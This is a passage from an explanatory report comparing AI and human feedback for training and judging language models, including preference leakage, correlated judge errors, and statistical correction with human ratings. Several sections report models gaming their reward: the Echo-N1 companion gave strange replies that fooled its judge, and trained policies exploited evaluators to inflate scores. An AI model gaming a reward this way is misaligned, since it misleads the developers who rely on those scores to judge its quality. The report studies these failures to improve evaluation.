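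The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of creatures also rose without them, by nearly the same proportion. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that the form of an answer spreads to new questions far more readily than its facts. Some of the answers containing creatures then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which OpenAI thinks strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

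OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had already begun training when the company found the cause. The model never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress the habit.

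People discovered the problem at each stage, and OpenAI contrasts it with faults that show up as a sudden fall in a test score. The word was easy to count once someone had identified it. The case is good evidence that a small preference in a reward can change a model's style well beyond the setting where the reward applied. But it is not evidence against AI feedback in particular, because OpenAI does not say whether a model or people produced the reward.

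### Judging whether a reply sounds human

AI judges may also be poor at recognizing unnatural conversation. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) describes how the company NatureSelect trained an AI companion, based on Qwen3 32B, to talk like a person. The company asked leading language models whether a given sentence came from a human or a machine, and they failed even after a moderate effort to improve the instructions. When the company used their verdicts as the reward, the reward kept rising while the companion produced strange replies that fooled the judge.

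Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that developers train most models to be helpful and harmless, not to recognise human speech. They therefore trained their own judge on sentences written by people and by models. When they trained it without the preceding conversation, it relied on superficial features of style and rewarded replies that sounded human but made no sense in context. To correct this, they added whole conversations to the training data, including some with mismatched turns. Human-written examples gave the judge better information but did not by themselves stop the companion from exploiting it.

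Asking a strong model to improve a reply could also make its tone worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and revised empathetic replies for the project. When it rewrote replies already rated 4 or 5 out of 5, it often made them less coherent or less empathetic, and some fell to a 3, so the team let it rewrite only replies rated 3 or lower.

A judge could fail to recognise who wrote a sentence and still recognise a good reply. *Echo-N1* relied on AI to decide which replies were empathetic. Zhang, Sun and colleagues argued that human annotators would favour the replies they would want themselves, while a model could be told to work out what a particular user needed. The annotators who had written the original conversations then checked the results.

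### Whether the source of feedback makes the difference

None of these studies isolates the effect of AI feedback on variety. That would require a matched comparison that measured how varied each model's writing was.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) comes closest to covering both kinds of feedback. The researchers studied five open models with 7 billion parameters before and after preference training, which used AI feedback for four models and human feedback for one. In one task, the models named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, while instructions or random variation made them imitate 150 different people. The researchers measured variety by comparing the differences between these imagined people with the differences between one person's own repeated answers. Real people scored 15.82, and no model came near that. In another task,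 the models judged which animals or politicians were most alike.

Murthy and colleagues found that preference training generally reduced variety in both tasks, although one pair of models was an exception in some settings. But their results can't be used to compare human and AI feedback, because the only model trained on human feedback was Llama 2 Chat, and they left the version from before that training out of both tasks for giving so many invalid answers. In every remaining pair, the trained model had received AI feedback, so the results show that variety can fall after AI feedback. Kirk and colleagues found a similar fall after human feedback, but in different models and with different measures.

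The policies that Lee and colleagues trained would suit such a test well, but quality ratings can't show whether one policy's summaries were less varied than the other's. The two policies often wrote similar summaries, so any difference in variety on that task may be small. But summaries leave little room for invention, and a difference in taste would be more likely to appear in a matched test on stories, jokes or advice.

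## Why benchmarks can miss the loss

Few benchmarks measure variety, so most would not detect its loss. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study of AI agents whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of testing while the variety of their output fell 6.5-fold. The study did not concern AI feedback, but it shows that a benchmark score can stay stable while another quality changes greatly. Benchmarks can also miss a loss in a quality they measure, such as factual accuracy or willingness to answer.

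### Averages and lost categories

Suppose that one kind of question makes up 2% of a benchmark, and that training raises the refusal rate on those questions from 5% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the overall refusal rate rises by only

$$0.02\times(90-5)=1.7\ \text{points}$$

On a test of 1,000 questions, that is 17 more refusals. If the model refused 5% of questions before training, and the developer tested the two versions on separate samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about 2 points. Giving both versions the same questions would make the change easier to detect, but a small improvement elsewhere could still hide it. If refusals on the other 98% of questions fell from 5% to 3%, the overall refusal rate would drop from 5% to 4.7%. Similarly, in Yue and Vance's experiment, the model that had lost the category of capitals of former states refused slightly fewer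 questions overall.

Reporting the category separately would make the loss obvious, since refusals would rise from 1 in 20 questions to 18 in 20. But the developer would have to think of the category first. If the benchmark reported results only for geography as a whole, and geography made up a fifth of the test, refusals there would rise by 8.5 points, and the developer couldn't tell from that figure that one small topic was responsible.

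Averages can also hide a weakness in the judge. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models in six areas, in most cases by having them pick the one good answer out of four. One model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 76.7 and came eighth among existing models. On precise instructions, such as a request to avoid the letter "u", it scored 37.2, where guessing would have scored 25. A developer who chose it for its average would train a policy to follow precise instructions using a reward model that usually picked the wrong answer.

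### Evaluators that share the judge's preferences

Many benchmarks for open-ended answers use an AI evaluator, which may have the same biases as the judge that supplied the training labels. Even a partly shared bias can hide a loss. If training lowers quality by one point but adds a style that the judge overrates by two points, an evaluator that overrates the style by one point would give the same score as before.

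In their 2024 study, Sharma and colleagues used the same model as critic and evaluator and gave it the same prompt in each role. They wanted the preferences used in training to match those used in evaluation as closely as possible, which they thought would also reduce concerns about over-optimisation. This setup favoured AI feedback, which raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for some base models that had learned from GPT-3.5's answers. But training on GPT-4's answers worked as well or better, and adding GPT-4's feedback after that brought little or no further gain. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

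The models in that study are long out of date, and we can't tell from its design whether people would have preferred imitation too, because GPT-4 was judging models that had learned to write like GPT-4. Later work suggests that this may have helped imitation more than it helped AI feedback.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how far judges favour models trained on their own output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. They compared these "students" in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with the students' teachers as judges. If $W_{\text{own}}$ is a student's win rate when its own teacher judges, and $W_{\text{other}}$ its win rate when the other student's teacher judges, the leakage score is the average over the two students of

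$$\frac{W_{\text{own}}-W_{\text{other}}}{W_{\text{own}}+W_{\text{other}}}$$

If each student won 60% of the time when its own teacher was the judge and 40% when the other teacher was, the score would be 20%. For students based on Mistral 7B, the average score across the two benchmarks was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama could still have been biased. If they preferred the same style, each would have favoured both students, and the score would not have shown it.

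Li, Sun and colleagues then varied the link between judge and student, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| How the student learned | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Imitated the judge's answers | 23.6% |
| Imitated a model that had imitated the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Imitated a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| Imitated a more distant relative of the judge | 2.8% |
| Trained with DPO on the judge's preferences | 5.2% |
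| Saw four of the judge's answers in the prompt | −2.7% |

AI feedback therefore passed on much less of the judge's preferences than imitation did. But the experiment used a single round of DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Longer training can produce answers that exploit even an evaluator not used in training, which is how the model in the Meta and Yale experiment got inflated Arena-Hard scores.

Much of the leakage came from presentation. In a later version of the test, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, so asking a judge whether it recognises an answer would not reveal the problem.

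These scores compare judges with one another, not with people. In a separate test on answers people had already compared, GPT-4's mistakes favoured models trained on its output more often than they counted against them, by 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced this gap to 7.3 points, while changing the prompt alone didn't help.

Using an evaluator from another developer may not be enough, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. To measure this, researchers can compare how often two models are both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often this would happen by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

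$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions if their errors were unrelated. If they match on 91%, $k$ is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to account for the models' probabilities and whether they chose the same wrong answer.

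Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, once by choosing from a list and once in their own words. Nine language models then judged the open answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. The more closely a model's errors resembled a judge's, the more of its answers the judge marked right, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

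Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. If this has continued since early 2025, today's judges may be better individually but less useful as checks on one another. However, the study shows a correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and its score. Goel and colleagues didn't make a model more similar to a judge to see whether its score would rise.

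Human feedback has the same weakness when people's approval is both the training reward and the test. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that failures in training and evaluation will then be correlated. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is an example.

### Judges that score well but choose badly

Developers often check an AI judge against human labels before training with it. A good result can mislead them if the check doesn't resemble the judge's task in training, which is to tell apart several answers to the same prompt.

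Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. Landesberg then selected the answer that GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt and calculated how much of the possible gain over a random choice this achieved:

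$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of judge's choice}-\text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best choice}-\text{quality of random choice}}$$

Recovery was only 21.0%, and GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to poor answers from every model, and GPT-5 correctly scored all of those answers low, but this doesn't help anyone choose between them. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied.

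Adding an obviously bad answer to each set raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the four original answers. Again, most comparisons were easy, so the overall scores hid the judge's weakness on the hard ones.

On 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21.1% when GPT-5 scored the answers separately to 61.2% when it compared them directly, but this advantage did not hold in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget. Recovery also varied by judge, ranging on a smaller sample from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. Landesberg took the reference scores as given and did not train any models, but common training methods such as GRPO also depend on differences between answers to the same prompt.

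Benchmark scores for reward models predict how well they select answers better than how well they train a language model. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven public tests. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated with the results at 0.87. The researchers also used 17 of the reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3. The weakest gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they were built on a different base model from the policy or had learned from different prompts.

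One reason is that a reward model in training scores only the policy's own answers, which may look quite unlike the benchmark's, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. Another is that some errors matter much more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show this in a simplified model where the answers have nothing in common. The push that training gives to an answer $y$ is

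$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. Suppose that a mediocre answer has a probability of 20% and a reward 0.1 above average, while an excellent one has a probability of 1% and a reward 0.8 above average. The mediocre answer gets a push of 0.02 and the excellent one 0.008, so training at first moves towards mediocrity. A judge that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a very low score would speed up progress. Errors on very unlikely answers, by contrast, would make almost no difference.

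Shang and colleagues then trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models. A reward model's accuracy in ranking answers poorly predicted how much the trained model improved, with correlations below 0.4 and sometimes below zero. Ignoring errors that are harmless under their theory usually improved the predictions, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. They used another reward model as a proxy for true quality throughout.

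The newest study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), found that more accurate judges can even train worse policies. It trained creative-writing judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some that reasoned before choosing between two stories and others that gave only a verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger "gold" judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the judges labeled the training data, the non-reasoning judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of comparisons. Further training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful. One reasoning judge trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than a later version did at 82.3%.

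The gold judge supplied these ratings, so they don't show that people would prefer the stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a policy began with the same line. A second AI evaluator preferred the policies trained without reasoning in only 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to half to confirm the result. The gold judge also gave its verdicts without reasoning. In the experiment at Meta and Yale, where the gold judge did reason, the judges that succeeded had copied its reasoning. Both results could mean that a policy scores best when its judge resembles the evaluator. Raychev and colleagues raised this possibility for their own study but did not test it. The two groups of judges had also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

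Most other evidence also suggests caution. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relationship between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that scoring better on the original RewardBench did not necessarily lead to a better score on Arena-Hard. However, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own test, which uses criteria tailored to individual users, predicts the results of selection and training much better than other benchmarks. A test closer to the intended use may therefore solve part of the problem. For now, a high benchmark score is a reason to try a judge, but the trained policy still needs its own evaluation.

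### Test formats that differ from ordinary use

Multiple-choice tests are cheap to score, but choosing an answer from a list is different from writing one. A model can rule out bad options or guess. If it knows a share $s$ of the answers and guesses among $m$ options for the rest, its score will be

$$s+\frac{1-s}{m}$$

If a model guesses at random on four-option questions when it doesn't know the answer, a drop from knowing 60% of the answers to knowing 50% lowers its score from 70% to 62.5%. The score therefore falls by only three-quarters of the loss in knowledge.

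A test's format can also prevent the behaviour that changed. A test that always requires the model to choose a listed option would probably miss much of the loss of former-state capitals, because the model still gave nearly all the right answers when Yue and Vance stopped it from refusing. A multiple-choice test also wouldn't detect false details in long explanations, because the model only selects an option.

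Open answers bring back the problem of marking. In Goel and colleagues' study, Qwen 2.5 7B got 41% of the multiple-choice questions right and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%. When the models wrote open answers to the questions instead, a larger Qwen judge passed 71% of the Qwen model's answers and 67% of the Llama model's. Some of the gap may come from the change of format. But the judge had no reference answers and came from the same family as the model it favoured, so the reversal is more likely to reflect the marking than a real advantage in open answers.

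### What ordinary benchmarks detect

Standard benchmarks sometimes show the damage. In the Tencent experiment, people preferred the trained model's answers, but its average score on four public tests fell, although most of the drop came from explanations that stopped its code from running. Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models are a clearer example. They scored high on RewardBench 2, but average scores on nine ordinary tests were enough to show that they did not improve the policy as much as other reward models did.

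Differences between reward models still show up more on some tests than on others. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes a 7-billion-parameter reward model that raised Arena-Hard scores mainly by making answers longer. A policy trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model scored about 3% higher on AIME25, a mathematics competition test, but the choice of reward model changed results on coding tests by less than 1%.

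Tests with an answer key best detect broad losses in work a program can check, such as solving maths problems, recalling short facts, writing code that runs or keeping to a word limit. Li, Sun and colleagues found the least preference leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems.

But an answer key usually covers only what the question asked for. For the poetry question in the Tencent experiment, a key that contained only the missing line would not have caught the inaccurate commentary the model added.

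## Testing with held-out human judgement

Tencent's experiment had no human-feedback model, and Lee and colleagues' matched comparison used tasks that were easy to judge. A better test would repeat the matched comparison on harder tasks, with raters who had no part in the training.

### The matched comparison

The experiment starts with one SFT model, one set of prompts and one set of answer pairs written by that model. People label every pair, and an AI judge labels the same pairs under the same written instructions. Researchers train one policy on each set of labels and save copies of both at several points. New raters then assess the policies' answers to prompts that neither policy has seen.

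If the starting models differed, a policy could do better because it started out better. If the prompts or answer pairs differed, as they did in Banerjee and colleagues' study, it would be unclear whether the labels or the training material caused an improvement. Different instructions cause a similar problem, because a judge told to penalise evasive answers will disagree with people who weren't told to.

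Both policies should also learn from the same number of labels. If the AI-feedback policy learned from a hundred times as many and won, it might have won because it had more labels, not better ones. AI labels are cheaper, though, and developers care about cost, so researchers could train a third policy on all the AI labels that the human budget would buy.

It is harder to train both policies under equal optimisation pressure. A consistent AI judge produces larger differences in reward than a divided group of people, so the same $\beta$ lets the AI-feedback policy move further from the SFT model. If its answers then got worse, the cause could be stronger optimisation rather than the AI feedback itself. Researchers can control for this by comparing the policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT model.

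Comparing several checkpoints shows whether a loss of quality comes from the labels or from training for too long. The loss might not appear at a single early checkpoint. If researchers also want to compare the policies at their best, they should choose each policy's best checkpoint using human ratings on a separate set of prompts. An AI judge might pick a checkpoint that had learned to match the judge's own preferences, and picking the checkpoint with the highest final score would favor those that scored well by chance.

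Whole training runs also vary by chance, as Yue and Vance found when they got uneven results with the same judge, so each policy needs several runs. Another policy, trained on labels from a second group of people, would provide a baseline. If the two human-feedback policies differed from each other as much as from the AI-feedback policy, switching to AI feedback would matter no more than switching to different labellers.

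The raters must be new because people who had labelled the training data would tend to favour the model trained on their preferences. They also shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and the answers should appear in random order, as they did in Weng and colleagues' human check. Researchers need to make sure the judgements are human, too. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes a study in which participants had to give written reasons for each choice, which the researchers ran through an AI-text detector. They excluded participants who had used generative AI to write their reasons and those who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison.

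Xu and colleagues at Microsoft trained policies on AI labels and on human labels, but only an AI judge has assessed the policies. A cheap first step would be to ask human raters to compare them without knowing which is which.

### Why raters should score answers as well as compare them

Comparisons can't reveal a loss that both policies share, so raters should also score each answer against a fixed standard. But scores and comparisons often conflict, even for the same answers.

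In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and GPT-3.5 judge answers from Alpaca 7B, an early open model. Both rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared answers in pairs, which they could call equal. The researchers then checked whether the answer with the higher rating had also won the comparison.

| Result for each pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
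|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agreed | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One found a winner, the other called the answers equal | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Ratings and comparison favoured opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The conflict rate of almost 60% overstates how seriously the ratings and comparisons disagreed, because most conflicts involved a tie and the answers in those pairs were usually close in quality. People also disagree with each other when they all do the same task. When Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth person's comparisons against the verdict of three others, the two matched only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. Still, the ratings were a poor guide to the comparisons. Unrelated ratings and comparisons would have agreed on about 33% of pairs for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

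Whether people rated or compared answers also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. Both policies in the matched comparison would learn from pairs, so testing them only with pairs could exaggerate how much either had improved on the SFT model.

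In a newer study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both compare and rate 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each type of painting. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the experts' agreement was 0.795 when they compared paintings and 0.697 when they rated them. Agreement was still higher for comparisons after the researchers equalised the number of judgements. But comparisons alone could not show whether a painting was good or merely better than the others, so the researchers used ratings on which the experts agreed closely to fix the scale. Paintings have no facts to check, so the relative strengths of comparisons and ratings may differ for chatbot answers.

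Comparisons seem to be riskier than separate scores for AI judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that assertive, wordy or flattering answers swayed judges more in comparisons than in separate scores, even though they were told to assess only whether the answer followed instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges kept picking winners between answers whose average scores differed by less than 0.4 on a 10-point scale. If people behave the same way, a preference for polish would affect their comparisons more than their scores, which is another reason to collect both.

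### When raters need expertise or time to check

Raters can agree closely and still miss whether an AI agent completed its task. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. The raters agreed well about how satisfying the conversations were. But according to a largely automatic check, the agent had failed its task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfying and 57.3% of the whole sample, so their satisfaction gave no information about success.

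The raters lacked evidence about the outcome, but they had not done their job badly, since a polite agent can leave a customer satisfied without having changed the booking. Bodhwani and colleagues found the same difference between two sets of instructions for AI judges on a larger set of conversations, 40.2% of which had failed. Among the conversations approved by a judge that could not see the task or the agent's actions, 32.7% had failed, compared with 20.0% for a judge that could see them.

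Whether raters need to be experts depends on what reference material they have. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) used two volunteers without professional credentials to assess answers on regulated subjects. Each item included the full policy that the answer had to follow, so the raters didn't need to know the law or medicine. Ordinary medical questions come with no such document, so testing answers to them requires people who know the subject, or raters with sources and enough time to look up each claim.

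Time limits can bias the comparison as well as add noise. If one policy writes longer answers with more claims, raters with three minutes will check a smaller share of its claims and miss more of its errors. Researchers could let raters take as long as they need, record how long they take, and have them mark each false statement. General readers could separately judge tone and clarity, where the goal is to measure their own reactions.

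### Reporting disagreement

Human ratings are themselves uncertain, which a single average does not show. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people compared each of 175 pairs of conversations and agreed on 47.4% of them, while two AI judges agreed with people 59.0% of the time on average. Much of the disagreement came from close cases. People called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while one AI judge called a tie for 0.6% of pairs and the other for 7.4%. With ties excluded, agreement rose to 65.1% between people and 76.3% between people and the AI judges.

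A report on the matched comparison should give the share of wins, losses and ties, and say how often the raters were unanimous. Two policies could both satisfy a majority of raters on 60% of prompts, even if everyone accepts one policy's answers and a third of people reject the other's. Results for experts and general readers should stay separate, because an average of the two describes neither group. Showing raters some pairs twice, in reverse order, also helps, because *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified people often contradicted themselves on complex, high-quality answers.

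Raters should give their verdicts before they discuss them. The two volunteers in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* first practised on 36 items that did not count towards the results, then rated 528 items independently. Together they then resolved the 100 items that met a rule for serious disagreement, such as a two-point gap on safety. Their original ratings stayed unchanged, so readers can see how much the discussion changed and don't mistake a verdict reached through discussion for an obvious one.

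### How many prompts the test needs

To detect a fall in satisfaction as large as Tencent's, from 62.9% to 58.3%, researchers need many more prompts than the 240 that Tencent used. The usual standards are a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. The number of prompts is then approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{\delta^2}$$

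where $\delta$ is the difference between the two satisfaction rates, here 0.0459 before rounding, and $d$ is the share of prompts on which the two models' verdicts differ. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

If each model answers its own sample of prompts, the verdicts are unrelated, $d$ is about 47.9%, and the test needs about 1,780 prompts per model. If both models answer the same prompts, most verdicts will match, because easy questions are easy for both. If verdicts differ on 15% of prompts, about 560 shared prompts are enough. On average, the second model would fail about 55 of those that the first answered well and succeed on 29 that the first failed. If verdicts differ on 30% of prompts, the test needs about 1,120 shared prompts.

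Sharing prompts reduces the number needed by a similar amount in practice. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated sample sizes for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The usual formula for separate samples gave a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a comparison on shared questions requires. Researchers can also end up with too few prompts, because several common calculators are designed for separate samples, and adjusting their output for shared prompts in the obvious way gives about half the right number. In one of Kotawala's examples, this shortcut gives 515 prompts when the test requires 1,028.

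If two models are judged on the same 240 prompts and receive different verdicts on 15% of them, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 7 points but only about a 45% chance of detecting Tencent's fall of 4.6. Many human evaluations are smaller. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a median of 100 texts, which on the same assumption would reliably detect only falls of about 11 points or more.

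The matched comparison may need more than 560 prompts for several reasons. The difference between the two policies could be smaller than the fall from the SFT model, and halving the difference quadruples the number, to about 2,230. Testing five checkpoints also gives five opportunities for a false alarm. A simple correction, which cuts the allowed risk of a false alarm to 1% per test, raises the number to about 830. Results on prompts about the same subject also tend to be correlated, so they carry less information than results on unrelated prompts. When Kotawala allowed for this on MMLU-Pro, the test could not reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten, up from four.

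A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the two policies are equally good. With 560 shared prompts and different verdicts on 15% of them, even an exact tie would be compatible with a loss of about 3 points. Researchers who want to show that AI feedback is an adequate substitute should decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then test whether the data rule out a larger one.

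Adding raters can't always make up for having too few prompts. In simulations from *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), metrics that count wins worked best with more items and fewer ratings of each. Extra ratings per item helped more when the metric measured how closely a model's output matched human ratings.

### Correcting many judge scores with a few human ones

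A thorough test would be expensive. Suppose three raters each assess the answers that the SFT model and three checkpoints of each policy give to 560 prompts. That makes 11,760 ratings. At five minutes per rating and $12 an hour, the rate paid in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, they would cost about $11,800, and experts would charge far more.

Prediction-powered inference offers a cheaper way to use human ratings. An AI judge scores a large number of answers, people rate a random sample that the judge has also scored, and the difference between them on that sample corrects the judge's overall result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for a judge that approves or rejects each answer. In simpler notation, it is

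$$\hat\theta=\hat p_{\text{all}}-\big(\hat p_{\text{sample}}-\hat h_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

where $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's approval rate on all the answers, and $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ and $\hat h_{\text{sample}}$ are the approval rates of the judge and of people on the shared sample. If the judge approves 70% of all answers, but 71% of a sample where people approve 63%, it is 8 points too generous. The corrected estimate is 62%.

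The method makes no assumption about why the judge is wrong, but it can't remove the uncertainty of a small human sample. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{e-(p-\theta)^2}{m}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge scored, $m$ the number that both scored, $p$ and $\theta$ the true approval rates of the judge and of people, and $e$ the share of answers on which they disagree. Suppose that $n$ is 10,000, $m$ is 500 and $e$ is 16%. The estimate then has a margin of error of 3.5 points, compared with 4.3 for the 500 human ratings alone. The judge's 10,000 scores are worth about 220 extra human ratings, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 270. If two models had separate samples of this size, the margin for the difference between them would be about 5 points, still too wide to confirm Tencent's fall.

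A newer version of the method, PPI++, weights the judge's scores by how informative they are. If the judge is useless, the estimate uses only the human ratings.

### Why each model needs its own correction

In the matched comparison, a judge's errors need to be measured separately for each policy, because one of the policies has learned from a judge's preferences. Suppose the results were as follows.

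| | AI-feedback policy | Human-feedback policy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's approval, all answers | 70% | 66% |
| Judge's approval, shared sample | 71% | 66% |
| People's approval, shared sample | 63% | 65% |
| Estimate with its own correction | 62% | 65% |

The AI-feedback policy is 4 points ahead in the judge's scores, but 3 points behind after each policy's score is corrected separately. Subtracting the same correction from both scores would leave the 4-point lead unchanged, no matter how many human ratings the correction was based on.

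The problem also occurs when comparing ordinary public models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions, which have known correct answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, as judged by Mistral Large, under different corrections.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
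| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected separately with PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

The shared correction made both results worse, and its confidence intervals excluded zero, so a researcher would have been confident that the weaker model in biology was better. This correction divides by the gap between the judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers. In biology that gap was 38 percentage points for Qwen but only 9 for Gemma, and dividing by such a small gap greatly magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead, and its interval also excluded the true value. Fiedler advises researchers to report the judge's error rates for each model and to weaken their claims when the judge is poor.

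A judge's error rates can also change during the training of a single policy, as they did in Zhou's maths experiment. A correction measured on the SFT model would not account for that change, so each checkpoint needs its own sample of human judgements.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package that applies prediction-powered inference to nine common statistical tests. In a demonstration, the package compared three models on 80 items each, with 25 human labels for calibration. It does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also found that tests run directly on a judge's numerical scores can produce the most false findings when the judge agrees almost perfectly with people. This is probably because a consistent judge with a small bias gives a precise estimate of the wrong number.

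### When a judge may stand in for raters

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether an LLM judge can replace human raters. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge may replace the human raters if it passes this comparison for at least half of them. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt.

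*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for projects where different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's and measures how much agreement changes. Agreement is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect. The judge passes if the data show that disagreement grows by no more than 10%. If people's agreement is 0.28, their disagreement is 0.72, so agreement may fall by up to 0.072.

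Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. The result depended heavily on the task. On MultiPref, a set of preferences between chatbot answers, agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a person and fell to 0.24 when GPT-5.6 Terra did. On a dataset about persuasion, no judge passed, and replacing a person with Gemini lowered agreement from 0.31 to 0.06. Omar and colleagues also checked the test itself on an image dataset with known answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and all 36 less accurate combinations failed.

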